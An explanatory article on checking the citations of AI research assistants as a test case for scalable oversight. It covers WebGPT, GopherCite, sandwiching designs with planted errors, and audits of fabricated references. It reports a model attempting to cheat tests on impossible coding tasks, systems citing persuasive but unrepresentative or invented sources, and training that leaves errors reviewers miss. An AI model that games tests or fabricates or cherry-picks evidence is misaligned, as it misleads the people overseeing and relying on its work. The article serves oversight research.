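# Checking citations as a test case for scalable oversight of AI research assistants

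## Research assistants, their citations and the problem of supervising them

An AI research assistant is an AI system that searches for sources and writes a cited answer or report. It combines a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce more text, with tools for searching the web and opening documents. Google added such a system to its Gemini app in late 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google opens updated Deep Research agent to developers with new API*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity have similar products. The versions that run many searches by themselves are usually called "deep research agents".

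Citations are a large part of the appeal of AI research assistants. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes the output as a structured report with citations or links "so you can verify the information". People mostly ask for such a report because they do not know the answer, so following up the citations may be the only check they can make. AI safety researchers have a wider interest in this check because AI systems are taking on research that people cannot easily judge. The field calls the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, and citations are a small case of it in which people can do much of the checking.

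### How a research assistant produces a report

An ordinary chatbot writes its answer in one pass. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, a standard Gemini model answers within seconds, while the research agent takes minutes to plan, search several sources and iterate before it answers. A UCCS help page, *What Is Deep Research?*, compares this to the difference between asking a colleague a quick question and sending them to the library for an afternoon.

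*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages. In planning, the system breaks the user's question into an ordered list of sub-goals. For a question about how to treat an illness, these might be to find the trials of each drug, the side effects and the current guidelines. The system then turns each sub-goal into search queries. The queries depend on the plan and on the evidence found so far, so a surprising result in one trial can change what the system looks for next. In the third stage, web exploration, the system runs the queries, opens pages and discards what is irrelevant or repetitive. It repeats the searching and reading until it has enough material or has used up its allotted computing time. In the last stage, it selects evidence, puts it in order and writes the report.

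Several models often share the job. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator assigns search tasks to reader agents, which extract snippets from documents and tag each with a source identifier in square brackets. An aggregator then merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report, and a writer composes the final text from the mini-reports. The writer in such a system may never see the page it cites, because it works from a summary of extracts. A mistake at any handover can reach the final report with a valid identifier still attached.

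Developers try to prevent this partly by instructing the model. The prompt in *DAGent* (2026), a design for a deep research agent, tells the model to keep a running "fact sheet" of figures and dates with their sources, to search again wherever the evidence is weak, and to make sure that the research supports every claim in the report. A language model can fail to follow such instructions without its report looking any different. Anthropic's research feature for its Claude models has a separate agent for citations, alongside a lead agent and sub-agents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks* explains that the citation agent goes through the documents and the report to locate the sources.

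### References from training and references from retrieval

A language model is trained on many bibliographies and can later write out a reference from whatever traces of them remain in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alternatively, an AI research assistant can search first and cite a page it has retrieved. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) call these approaches parametric and non-parametric in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*. In medicine, *MedCite* (2025) compares a model that supplies references from its training with a system that draws them from PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers.

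When a model cites from training, it does not consult the cited work. It generates the author, title and year as it does any other text, so the citation can be accurate, garbled or invented. Retrieval removes most of that risk because the identifier leads to a document that the search tool returned, but the document may not support the sentence that cites it.

It also matters when the system finds the source. Schreieder and colleagues distinguish systems that retrieve documents before writing, systems that write first and then look for evidence, and systems that decide when to search as they write. (A user can also paste the documents in, which makes retrieval unnecessary.) A source found after a sentence was written cannot be the reason the system wrote it, even if the two agree. A system that searches first can still answer from what it learned in training and cite a retrieved page on the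 same subject.

Most systems place each reference directly after the statement it is cited for, so a reader can check a report claim by claim. A claim is one statement that a reader can judge on its own. A sentence may contain several claims, and a reader cannot always tell which of them a reference at the end is meant to support.

### Scalable oversight

The term scalable oversight comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which explains it with a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot's designers would reward it according to how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Training requires many thousands of trials, and nobody has a few hours to inspect each one, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals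 track the real aim imperfectly. A robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt can earn its reward by pushing the mess under the rug.

In that example, a person could judge the work properly, given the time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where more time may not help. Its illustration, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is a group of people without medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model, with no clinician to ask and no access to the medical literature. The model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician could read, along with plenty that is outdated or debunked, and the group has no straightforward way to tell which it is getting. Together, the two accounts give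 the now common meaning of scalable oversight, which is methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform the people supervising them.

The overseer is whoever has to judge the system's output, either a person or a weaker AI model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as a search for procedures by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. An older idea, "informed oversight", is to train a system to produce a report alongside its work that helps the overseer evaluate it. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* credits this idea to the researcher Paul Christiano. References are a modest version of such a report, and both have an obvious weakness because the system being evaluated picks the evidence.

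A reader of an AI-written research report usually has both problems. Redoing the research would take days or weeks, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a check that is possible in principle, with enough research and effort, may still be infeasible in practice. The reader may also lack the training to tell a good clinical trial from a bad one. The reader therefore needs something easier to check that still carries information about the quality of the whole report. Citations seem a natural candidate. Checking them also takes work, and Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main burden on a careful reader is tracing which passage supports which sentence. Still, opening one page and looking for one figure takes minutes. The risk is that a report can have tidy references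 and be wrong, which is the same problem Amodei and colleagues saw in the cleaning robot.

### From clear criteria to hard-to-supervise tasks

How much a quick check can establish depends on the task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. When a task is fuzzy, there are no such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

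Fuzziness alone does little harm. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although few people could write down the rule they use, and so human judgement gives a perfectly good signal for training or testing a system on that task. The trouble starts where the judgement itself is unsound. A hard-to-supervise task is a task without clear criteria of success on which human judgement is systematically flawed. "Systematically" is the important word. If people made random mistakes, a larger panel of judges would average them out, whereas a shared bias survives any number of judges. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiment and then Einstein's theory forced them to give it up. (Their own worry is whether AI systems that learn on easier stand-in tasks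 will do well on tasks of this sort.)

How hard a task is to supervise also depends on the overseer. A specialist may find it easy where a lay reader finds it impossible. Some questions are hard for everyone. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith places many of them in conceptual research, where the main method of evaluation is that "humans think about it". He considers this rather weak compared with the experiments of ordinary science.

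*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of check by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. Software that verifies formal proofs comes first, and a model's opinion of its own work comes last. Grounding in cited sources comes fourth, below executable tests and physical experiments but above the judgement of human experts. It ranks above expert judgement because the ranking favours checks that are independent of the system being tested. A published paper does not change to suit the report that cites it, while a persuasive report can mislead an expert. But the paper provides an independent check only on claims about what it contains.

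### Six questions about one sentence

Suppose that someone asks a research assistant how to treat an illness that tends to come back, and the report contains this sentence: "Drug X cut relapses by 30% [Smith 2021], so it should be first-line treatment." First-line treatment is what doctors try before anything else. The drug, the paper and the numbers below are all invented. The sentence makes two claims, a result and a recommendation. The reference belongs to the result, though the "so" lends some of its authority to the recommendation. A careful reader could ask:

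1. Does Smith 2021 exist?
2. Does it report that drug X cut relapses by 30%?
3. Did the system rely on it?
4. Is Smith right?
5. Did the report leave out contrary evidence?
6. Does the recommendation follow?

Existence means that the cited work or page is real and is the one the reference describes. A program can look up the full reference-list entry in a bibliographic database and compare authors, title, journal and year. The criteria are clear, but a person may have to settle awkward cases, such as a preprint whose title changed on publication or a journal that the database does not cover.

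A citation supports a claim, a property many papers call attribution, if a reader of the cited source would agree that the source states or implies the claim. Support can fail even when every reference is real. Search tools often match texts by topic, and Rasheed and colleagues explain that a claim of the form "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" will bring up papers that mention both, whether they show that the treatment works, show that it fails or study something else. A second language model can compare the paper with the claim and judge whether the paper supports it, so a machine can also do most of this work if it has access to the paper, which may be behind a paywall.

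Whether a paper supports a claim can depend on how the claim is read. Suppose Smith gave drug X to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and 35 patients relapsed on the drug compared with 50 on the placebo. The relative reduction is (50 − 35) / 50, or 30%, and the absolute reduction is 15 percentage points. Smith 2021 supports the claim that the drug "cut relapses by 30%" if that means the relative reduction, which is how most specialists would read it. A lay reader could easily take it to mean that 30 in every 100 patients were spared a relapse.

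A system relies on a source if the source shaped what it wrote, rather than being attached afterwards. Reading the report and the paper cannot settle this, because the model may have met the 30% figure in training and written the same sentence from memory. A log can show that the system opened Smith 2021, but not that it used what it read. An experiment can settle the matter by changing the figure in the retrieved text from 30% to 12% and running the system again to see which number it writes. *Cited but Unused* (2026) uses this method, replacing the value in every passage that contains it, so that an answer with the old value must come from memory. Users of commercial products generally cannot run this test, because it requires control over what the system reads. Even then, the result shows how the system behaves on repeated runs, not whether it relied on the source when it wrote the original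 sentence.

Looking up the reference again will confirm that Smith wrote 30%, but the paper is only one piece of evidence about whether that figure holds for patients. A close reading can turn up warning signs, such as many patients dropping out or doctors knowing which patients had the drug. With 100 patients in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval around the 15-point difference runs from about 1.5 to 28.5 points, so the trial is compatible with almost no benefit and with nearly twice the benefit Smith reported. Narrowing that range would take more patients, preferably studied by another team.

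Omitted evidence is even harder to detect, because a citation check covers only the references in the report. Suppose two larger trials published in 2023 found no difference between drug X and a placebo. Smith 2021 predates them and the report leaves them out, but every reference in the report still passes. To find the trials, the overseer has to run a new search and decide which studies count and when to stop looking, which means redoing part of the research.

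The recommendation could be wrong even if Smith were right and the report had left nothing out. An older drug might prevent half of all relapses, or drug X might damage the liver in one patient in fifty, a harm that doctors and patients would have to weigh against the relapses the drug prevents. The claim that Smith 2021 supports covers neither possibility. The research assistant could also cite a clinical guideline that recommends drug X as first-line treatment, and a checker could confirm that the guideline exists and contains the recommendation. But the reader would still not know whether the panel that wrote the guideline had weighed the evidence well.

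## The argument for using citations as a test task

Anyone who designs a method for supervising AI research can only tell whether it works by trying it on questions whose answers they know. Citations offer a large supply of such questions. The argument for using them as a test task has five premises:

1. Citation questions have a ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on what the overseer or the research assistant says.
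2. Checking a citation costs much less than doing the research.
3. Current systems still get citations wrong often enough to measure.
4. The errors resemble those that people fear in AI research at large.
5. What researchers learn from citations carries over to claims without references.

If the first four held and the fifth failed, the test task would be a good way to study citations but little else. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth, which is also the hardest to test.

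### WebGPT and GopherCite

Developers train language models partly by asking people to rate answers, and the raters often cannot tell whether an answer is true. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to make the raters' job easier by having the model collect references. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting extracts, which the software saved with the page's title and domain name. The model then received the question and the saved extracts and wrote an answer that cited them. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted rating. In 56% of comparisons, raters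 preferred its answers to those that people had written with the same browser.

Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and checking them from scratch often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Nakano and colleagues argued that comparing a claim with an extract from a cited source is much easier. It is also easier to write clear instructions for that comparison, so raters agree more often. But they saw that training a model on these ratings rewards it for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't reflect the evidence fairly. In one failure they highlighted, their model, WebGPT, answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

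DeepMind's GopherCite narrowed the raters' comparison further. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which is built from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. GopherCite sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and writes candidate answers, each based on a long passage from one of the pages found. Each answer has one quotation. While the model is quoting, the software lets it produce only word sequences that occur in the page, so the quotation is always genuine.

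Human raters judged whether each response was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs and used it to choose among as many as 64 candidates. They gave the reward model the quotation but not the rest of the page, to match what the raters saw, so neither the raters nor the model were well placed to detect a quotation that misrepresented its source.

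Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. Answers and evidence prepared by people scored 83.5% on the factual set. GopherCite could decline to answer when the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%. The score therefore picked out many of the answers that raters would have rejected, which is useful to an overseer who has time to check only a few.

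Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Gopher without quotations had scored 21.2%, so the quotations made answers to these questions barely more truthful. Menick and colleagues warn in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true." For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A true answer would have been hard to support, because few pages state that the drink does not make wings grow.

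WebGPT did better on the same test, giving answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time, more often than any version of GPT-3 without the browser. Nakano and colleagues credit the search engine's filtering and their instructions to raters to favour trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. The two teams used different models and raters, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that performance depends heavily on which sources a system may use, and checking whether a source supports a claim does not test whether the source is reliable.

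### Supervising the steps of research

WebGPT and GopherCite both learned from ratings of finished answers. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, proposed supervising the steps towards an answer instead, and used literature review as its example. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them might first specify the kind of supplement and the benefit they have in mind. They would then search for papers and check whether each one studied people like them, was a randomised trial and had an acceptable risk of bias. They would discard the papers that failed and summarise the rest. An overseer can judge each of these steps without knowing whether iron supplements work.

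Ought preferred supervising a system's process to supervising its outcomes for two reasons. Some outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years, take too long to arrive to be used for training. And a system trained on a measure of outcomes will eventually find ways to score well on it without doing what people wanted. Ought placed WebGPT between the two approaches because it works through recognisable steps but learns its search strategy from ratings of the final answer.

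Checking whether a source supports a claim is one step in such a review. The proposal also covers how the system chose the papers and why it excluded some. Ding and colleagues make a related point about research agents, which is that an overseer who receives only the finished output cannot see the internal failures that are most likely to matter. But Ought also described the pressure to train a whole system for one overall score. This nearly always improves the score, while also causing the separate components to stop doing the jobs they were designed for. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced the more structured ones.

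Supervising steps also requires known answers. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which applied Ought's approach to questions about scientific papers, the developers started with a trivial breakdown of the task and compared the results with gold-standard answers. They traced each failure to a particular step, split or repaired that step, and tried again. Without the gold-standard answers, they would not have known which steps to repair.

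### What each premise requires

Citation questions have a ground truth only if competent people with access to the source reach the same verdict without relying on the research assistant. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, call scientific citations "uniquely verifiable", which is close to right when the question is whether the cited work exists. Whether the work supports the claim depends on readers' judgment, so the ground truth for that question is only as firm as the agreement between careful readers.

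The person or model applying the standard can also make mistakes. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes two reports that cited the same real figure of about 15.4 billion yuan. A model judge called the figure fabricated in one report, because it lacked the relevant knowledge, and accepted it in the other. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms. A correct answer exists in such cases, but researchers who use the checker's output as the answer key will sometimes mark a correct overseer wrong.

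Checking citations takes little work compared with redoing the literature search by hand, but not compared with the work the machine did. If a research assistant writes a report with 100 citations in ten minutes and each takes a person five minutes to check, the checking takes more than eight hours. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that this imbalance is now general in science, because AI has made plausible papers easy to produce but not proportionately easier to verify. Each new reader also has to repeat the verification. A test task is less demanding, because researchers have to do a full check only once, on a sample they choose, and can then use the results in many experiments.

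Only some kinds of citation error are frequent enough to be useful for comparing methods of supervision. Invented references are increasing but still rare. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences, in which the share of papers with such references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Because human authors submitted these papers, the figures reflect the invented references that people failed to remove rather than how often models err. Citations that don't support the claims attached to them are much more common in the reports of AI systems. Rasheed and colleagues cite an evaluation of deep research agents in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Even at 80%, a sample of 200 citations would contain about 40 faulty ones, enough to compare two methods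 of supervision if the difference between them is large.

Error rates also go out of date. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could identify the paper referred to in a passage from a machine-learning paper. The models were right 4.2% to 18.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for people. A system from the same team that could search for papers and read them reached 35.3%. The team offered CiteME as a testbed for attribution, but a testbed that relies on natural errors is useful only while systems still make them.

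Some citation errors resemble the errors people fear more than others do. Zhao and colleagues regard invented references as the "most measurable instance" of a problem that probably affects all knowledge work. Yet an invented reference is unusually easy to catch, since one search exposes it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that survive review. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The citation error most like these is a misleading choice of evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of a system that cites one study to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it.

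Other errors that people fear have no counterpart in a single citation. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new AI model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how such models work, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would be. A report could cite and describe each one accurately and still reach a conclusion that is far too confident.

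The last premise is that lessons from checking citations carry over to other work. This could mean that a supervision procedure that helps people catch bad citations should also help them catch bad arguments, or that a system trained to cite honestly should also be honest where it has nothing to cite. Either could be true without the other. For example, a procedure that sends people back to the source can't help when there is no source, even if the system's honesty does carry over.

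Both versions involve a proxy task, the easier task on which researchers train or test a system, and a target task, the harder one on which they want good performance. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether success on the proxy task carries over to the target task without a way to judge performance on the target task. If researchers could judge that well, they would have less need of the proxy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict whether success will carry over, or getting better at judging the target task.

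In the meantime, researchers can use target tasks that are hard for only some people. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can judge and a layperson cannot, and research problems whose solutions were published after the model's training data ends. Researchers could likewise develop a method for checking whether a source supports a claim, then test it on whether a trial's finding held up in later, larger trials. GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA are a small early example, because raters judged the same answers for both support and truth. Success on one was a poor guide to success on the other, although TruthfulQA uses questions chosen to mislead.

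### How to build an oversight experiment on citations

The standard design for testing a method of supervision is called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model's ability lies between that of a typical person and that of an expert. Non-experts then use the method under test to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only judge how well the non-experts did at the end. Bowman and colleagues explain that the non-experts stand in for the position everyone will be in with more capable systems, but in the experiment, experts can catch the mistakes before they do any harm.

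A version for citations needs an assistant, an overseer, an answer key, some planted errors and a score. The assistant is a research system that writes cited answers and can respond to the overseer's questions. The overseer has to decide which citations are sound without being able to check them fully. The overseer could be a layperson with ten minutes and only the abstracts of the cited papers, or a weaker model without a search tool. A separate team with full texts, databases and plenty of time checks the citations fully to produce the answer key, which the researchers withhold until the overseer has finished.

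Researchers who plant errors in citations know for certain that those citations are wrong, which no check could establish. They could change the 30% in the sentence about drug X to 45%, or replace Smith 2021 with a real paper on the same drug that measured something else. An overseer might catch the altered number with one search, but would have to understand what the study measured to catch the substituted paper. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes instructions for planting errors that are hard to spot in reasoning problems. A model drafts at least three wrong solutions, rates how plausible each one is and keeps the best. The instructions favour conceptual mistakes over arithmetic slips, which a strong AI system would be unlikely to make.

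The results will also depend on whether overseers know there are errors to find, because people who expect planted errors will look harder than someone reading a report at work. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing how well AI systems judge scientific material, starts from a verified answer, introduces one known error and compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to audit. A citation experiment could make the same comparison with human overseers.

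For the score, researchers can borrow a measure called performance gap recovered from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Applied to an assisted overseer, it is:

performance gap recovered = (assisted overseer − overseer alone) / (full check − overseer alone)

Suppose that an overseer judges 60% of citations correctly alone and 81% with assistance, while a full check is right on 95%. The full check falls short of 100% because even careful people with every source in front of them miss some planted errors. The gap between the overseer alone and the full check is 95 − 60 = 35 points, and assistance closes 81 − 60 = 21 of them, so the score is 21/35 = 60%. A score of 0% would mean that assistance made no difference, and 100% would mean that the assisted overseer was as accurate as the full check.

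Burns and colleagues devised the measure for a different situation. They trained a strong model on a weak model's flawed labels, then compared it with the weak model and with a strong model trained on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between those two when it learned from a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2. In that setting the strong model improves on its supervisor's labels, whereas in a citation experiment the supervisor improves with help. The measure is calculated the same way in both, but a good result in one does not predict a good result in the other.

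Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment in 2022, and their results allow the same calculation. Participants answered specialised exam questions with 57.2% accuracy alone and 75.4% with an unreliable chat assistant. If the ceiling is the published estimate of 90% for experts, the assistance closed 18.2 of 32.8 percentage points, or 55% of the gap. On questions about long stories under a five-minute limit, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 76.8% against a ceiling of 93.5%, which is 63% of the gap. These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers left out two of the ten participants, who had done very well unaided, and they revealed the right answer after each question, which no real overseer would have. Even when the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

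Performance gap recovered can mislead when the gap is small. If the overseer alone gets 92% right and the full check gets 95%, an increase of 1.5 points counts as half the gap, though it could easily be chance. Accuracy is also a poor measure when most citations are sound. An overseer who approves everything in a list of 95 good citations and 5 bad ones is 95% accurate but catches none of the errors. It is better to plant enough errors to balance good and bad citations, and to report both the share of errors caught and the share of good citations wrongly rejected. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* uses another measure, the "agent score difference", which is how much better an AI system scores under a given oversight method when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

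The comparison should also include an overseer who simply talks to a current model. *Confirmation bias* recommends a baseline called open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it has chosen. If an elaborate method of supervision does no better than this baseline, it has added nothing, however much of the gap it recovers.

No published study appears to have run this complete design on citations, though researchers have tried several of its parts elsewhere. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted single flaws in proposals for machine-learning experiments and asked models to compare the sound and flawed versions. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two versions affected their answers. The paper treats its accuracy figures as optimistic because real proposals may contain several interacting weaknesses and a reviewer has no clean copy for comparison. Bowkis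 and colleagues propose, as future work, something closer to the full design, in which one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team would try to find them with AI help.

### Proofs, code and reading passages

Formal proofs have a much better checker than citations do. A program such as Lean accepts or rejects every step of a proof, so the ground truth is nearly exact and checking takes little effort. People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Ma describes how mathematicians use Lean to divide a long theorem into a network of small claims that different people can work on separately, and proposes a similar map of claims, evidence and assumptions for other research. But Ma accepts that outside mathematics the map can only make an argument easier to inspect, because there is no formal proof to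 check. An overseer who practises on proofs gets little experience of weighing incomplete evidence, which takes up much of a research report.

Code is closer to ordinary research work, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has already applied sandwiching to it. Users direct a strong model to write software they lack the expertise to specify or verify, and an expert who took no part judges the result. Automated tests make much of the checking easy, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. AI systems can also game them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time, according to Anthropic figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. Code can also run correctly and still ruin an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under study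 that it is being tested.

Reading passages, like the stories in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, have the advantage that everything relevant is on the page. Each story is about 5,000 words long, so a full check takes 15 to 30 minutes of reading. One participant found it most reliable to ask the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer and then look for it in the story. This is citation checking on a small scale. The important simplification is that the assistant, though it can pick a misleading passage, cannot leave out another source that contradicts the story.

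Citations are a more realistic test than a closed passage because a research assistant can leave out any paper ever published. This also makes the answer key less reliable, since papers sit behind paywalls, web pages change and databases have gaps. Random mistakes in the key are tolerable. If 5% of its verdicts were wrong at random, the overseer in the earlier example would appear to improve from 59% to about 78% instead of from 60% to 81%. Mistakes that the key shares with the assistant are worse. If the key comes from a model judge with the same gaps in its knowledge as the assistant, an overseer will score well by accepting the assistant's errors and lose marks by catching them.

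## Whether the cited source exists

Checking whether a cited work exists is the most mechanical part of citation checking, and programs can now do it for millions of references. Researchers have run such programs on published papers and AI systems' answers. Their estimates of the share of references that are fabricated, meaning the cited work does not exist, range from about 4 in 100,000 to more than half. Some of that spread is real, because early chatbots invented references far more often than scientists do. The rest comes from errors in the checkers and disagreement about what counts as fabricated.

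### How an existence checker works

The reference-list entry for Smith 2021 would probably include a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article. A detailed checking procedure comes from İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. Slightly simplified, it goes as follows:

1. Extract each entry from the paper and pick out its title, its DOI and any preprint number.
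2. Look up the DOI and compare the title registered for it with the title in the reference.
3. If that does not confirm the reference, look up the preprint number on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Compare the first title as well as the latest one, because authors sometimes rename their papers.
4. If neither number confirms the reference, search for it in Crossref, a registry of publishers' records, and in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. (Many other checkers use Semantic Scholar, a similar index.)
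5. Record the reference as found, not found or not checkable.

Cited titles often differ slightly from the official record, so the program scores their similarity by counting the letters it would have to change to turn one into the other. İlter accepts a score of 85% or more and treats anything from 50% to 85% as a partial match. İlter also requires every substantive word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record, because different papers can have very similar titles. For example, "Aspirin for the prevention of relapse in adults" and "Heparin for the prevention of relapse in adults" would be different papers, but their titles are about 94% similar.

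"Not checkable" covers entries with too little text to search for and lookups that failed because a database did not respond. Web pages, software and datasets go into a separate category because they would not normally be in an index of papers. References still in doubt go through a second search that compares authors as well as titles, and then a person checks them.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that relies more on language models. One model reads the references off the page. The system accepts a reference at once if it closely matches one it has already verified, which is fast but could let through a slightly altered copy of a genuine reference. Otherwise it searches the web, and a second model compares the reference's title, authors, venue and identifier with the results. The system checks Google Scholar and publishers' records only if that comparison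 fails. It must label each reference "real" or "fake", so it labels a genuine work as fake if it cannot find it.

### Why a failed lookup is not proof of fabrication

Every database of scholarly work has gaps, and theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often missing. Of the 326 references İlter still doubted after the automatic steps, only 13 were fabrications. Another 189 were real works, cited correctly or under a later title. There were also 79 blog posts, reports and similar items, 19 real works missing from the indexes, and 18 real works whose entries had lost text during extraction.

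Databases also contain mistakes. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, compared references in computing-education papers with the records of ACM, a large computer-science publisher. They examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the record. In the largest group, 229 references, the paper had printed the reference correctly and ACM's data were wrong. In one record, a stray space had split the surname Chesñevar in two. ACM also displays some codes that look like DOIs but were never registered, so they do not link to anything.

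A lookup can fail for reasons unrelated to the reference. DBLP, an index of computer-science papers, refused İlter's automated requests throughout the study. A checker that treated every refusal as "not found" would have wrongly reported many references as fabricated that week, and fewer once the service recovered.

A successful lookup doesn't prove that the cited source exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 citations were fabricated. GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of these, and 21 of the DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles. A program that tested only whether a DOI works would have passed these 21 citations. A title search can also turn up a source that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries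 that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them.

### İlter's audit and re-audit

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models could not be traced, and took this as evidence that invented references were endemic. A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures. İlter rechecked the data and, in November, published a new version that withdrew the result.

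The original program read the citations from PDF files, and the extraction often lost the spaces between words. When the space after a DOI was lost, the program treated the DOI and the words after it as a single DOI, which did not resolve. Of the 154 citations that it labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had been cut short. Titles that had lost their spaces failed to match their records. The program also counted fragments of tables as citations, and it recovered no references from 16 of the 50 papers, which together contained a third of all the references.

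For the re-audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files used to typeset the papers, where references are already separate from the rest of the text. This produced 9,281 references. İlter set aside 269 that were web pages and the like or that could not be checked, leaving 9,012. The program confirmed 8,645 of them and found 41 more that were real works with a faulty identifier. Manual review of the other 326 found the 13 fabrications, which are 0.14% of the 9,012 references (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Four references remained unresolved, and if all four were fabricated the rate would be 0.19%.

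İlter also traced the 939 citations behind the original 17.0%. The new program confirmed 652 of them as real. Another 208 matched nothing in the source files and were probably table fragments and broken lines. None of the 939 was a fabrication, and nine of the 13 actual fabrications were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing. The first audit had therefore overstated the problem more than a hundredfold.

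The corrected rate is much more credible, but it comes from 50 papers on one subject, posted within four and a half months. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. Without those two, the rate would be about 2 in 8,500, so another sample of 50 papers could easily give a figure several times higher or lower. The confidence interval understates this uncertainty because it treats each reference as independent. An AI assistant also drafted the verdicts in the manual review. İlter reviewed them, but no second person checked them independently.

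### Chimeric references

Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications were chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real method for getting a language model to improve its own answers. The entry has the correct arXiv number but invented authors, and it adds "with GPT-4" to the end of the title. Anyone who looks up the number will find a real paper on the right subject, which seems to confirm the reference. Another entry names a real system, ContrastiveMix, and the right conference, but gives the wrong authors and a different research topic.

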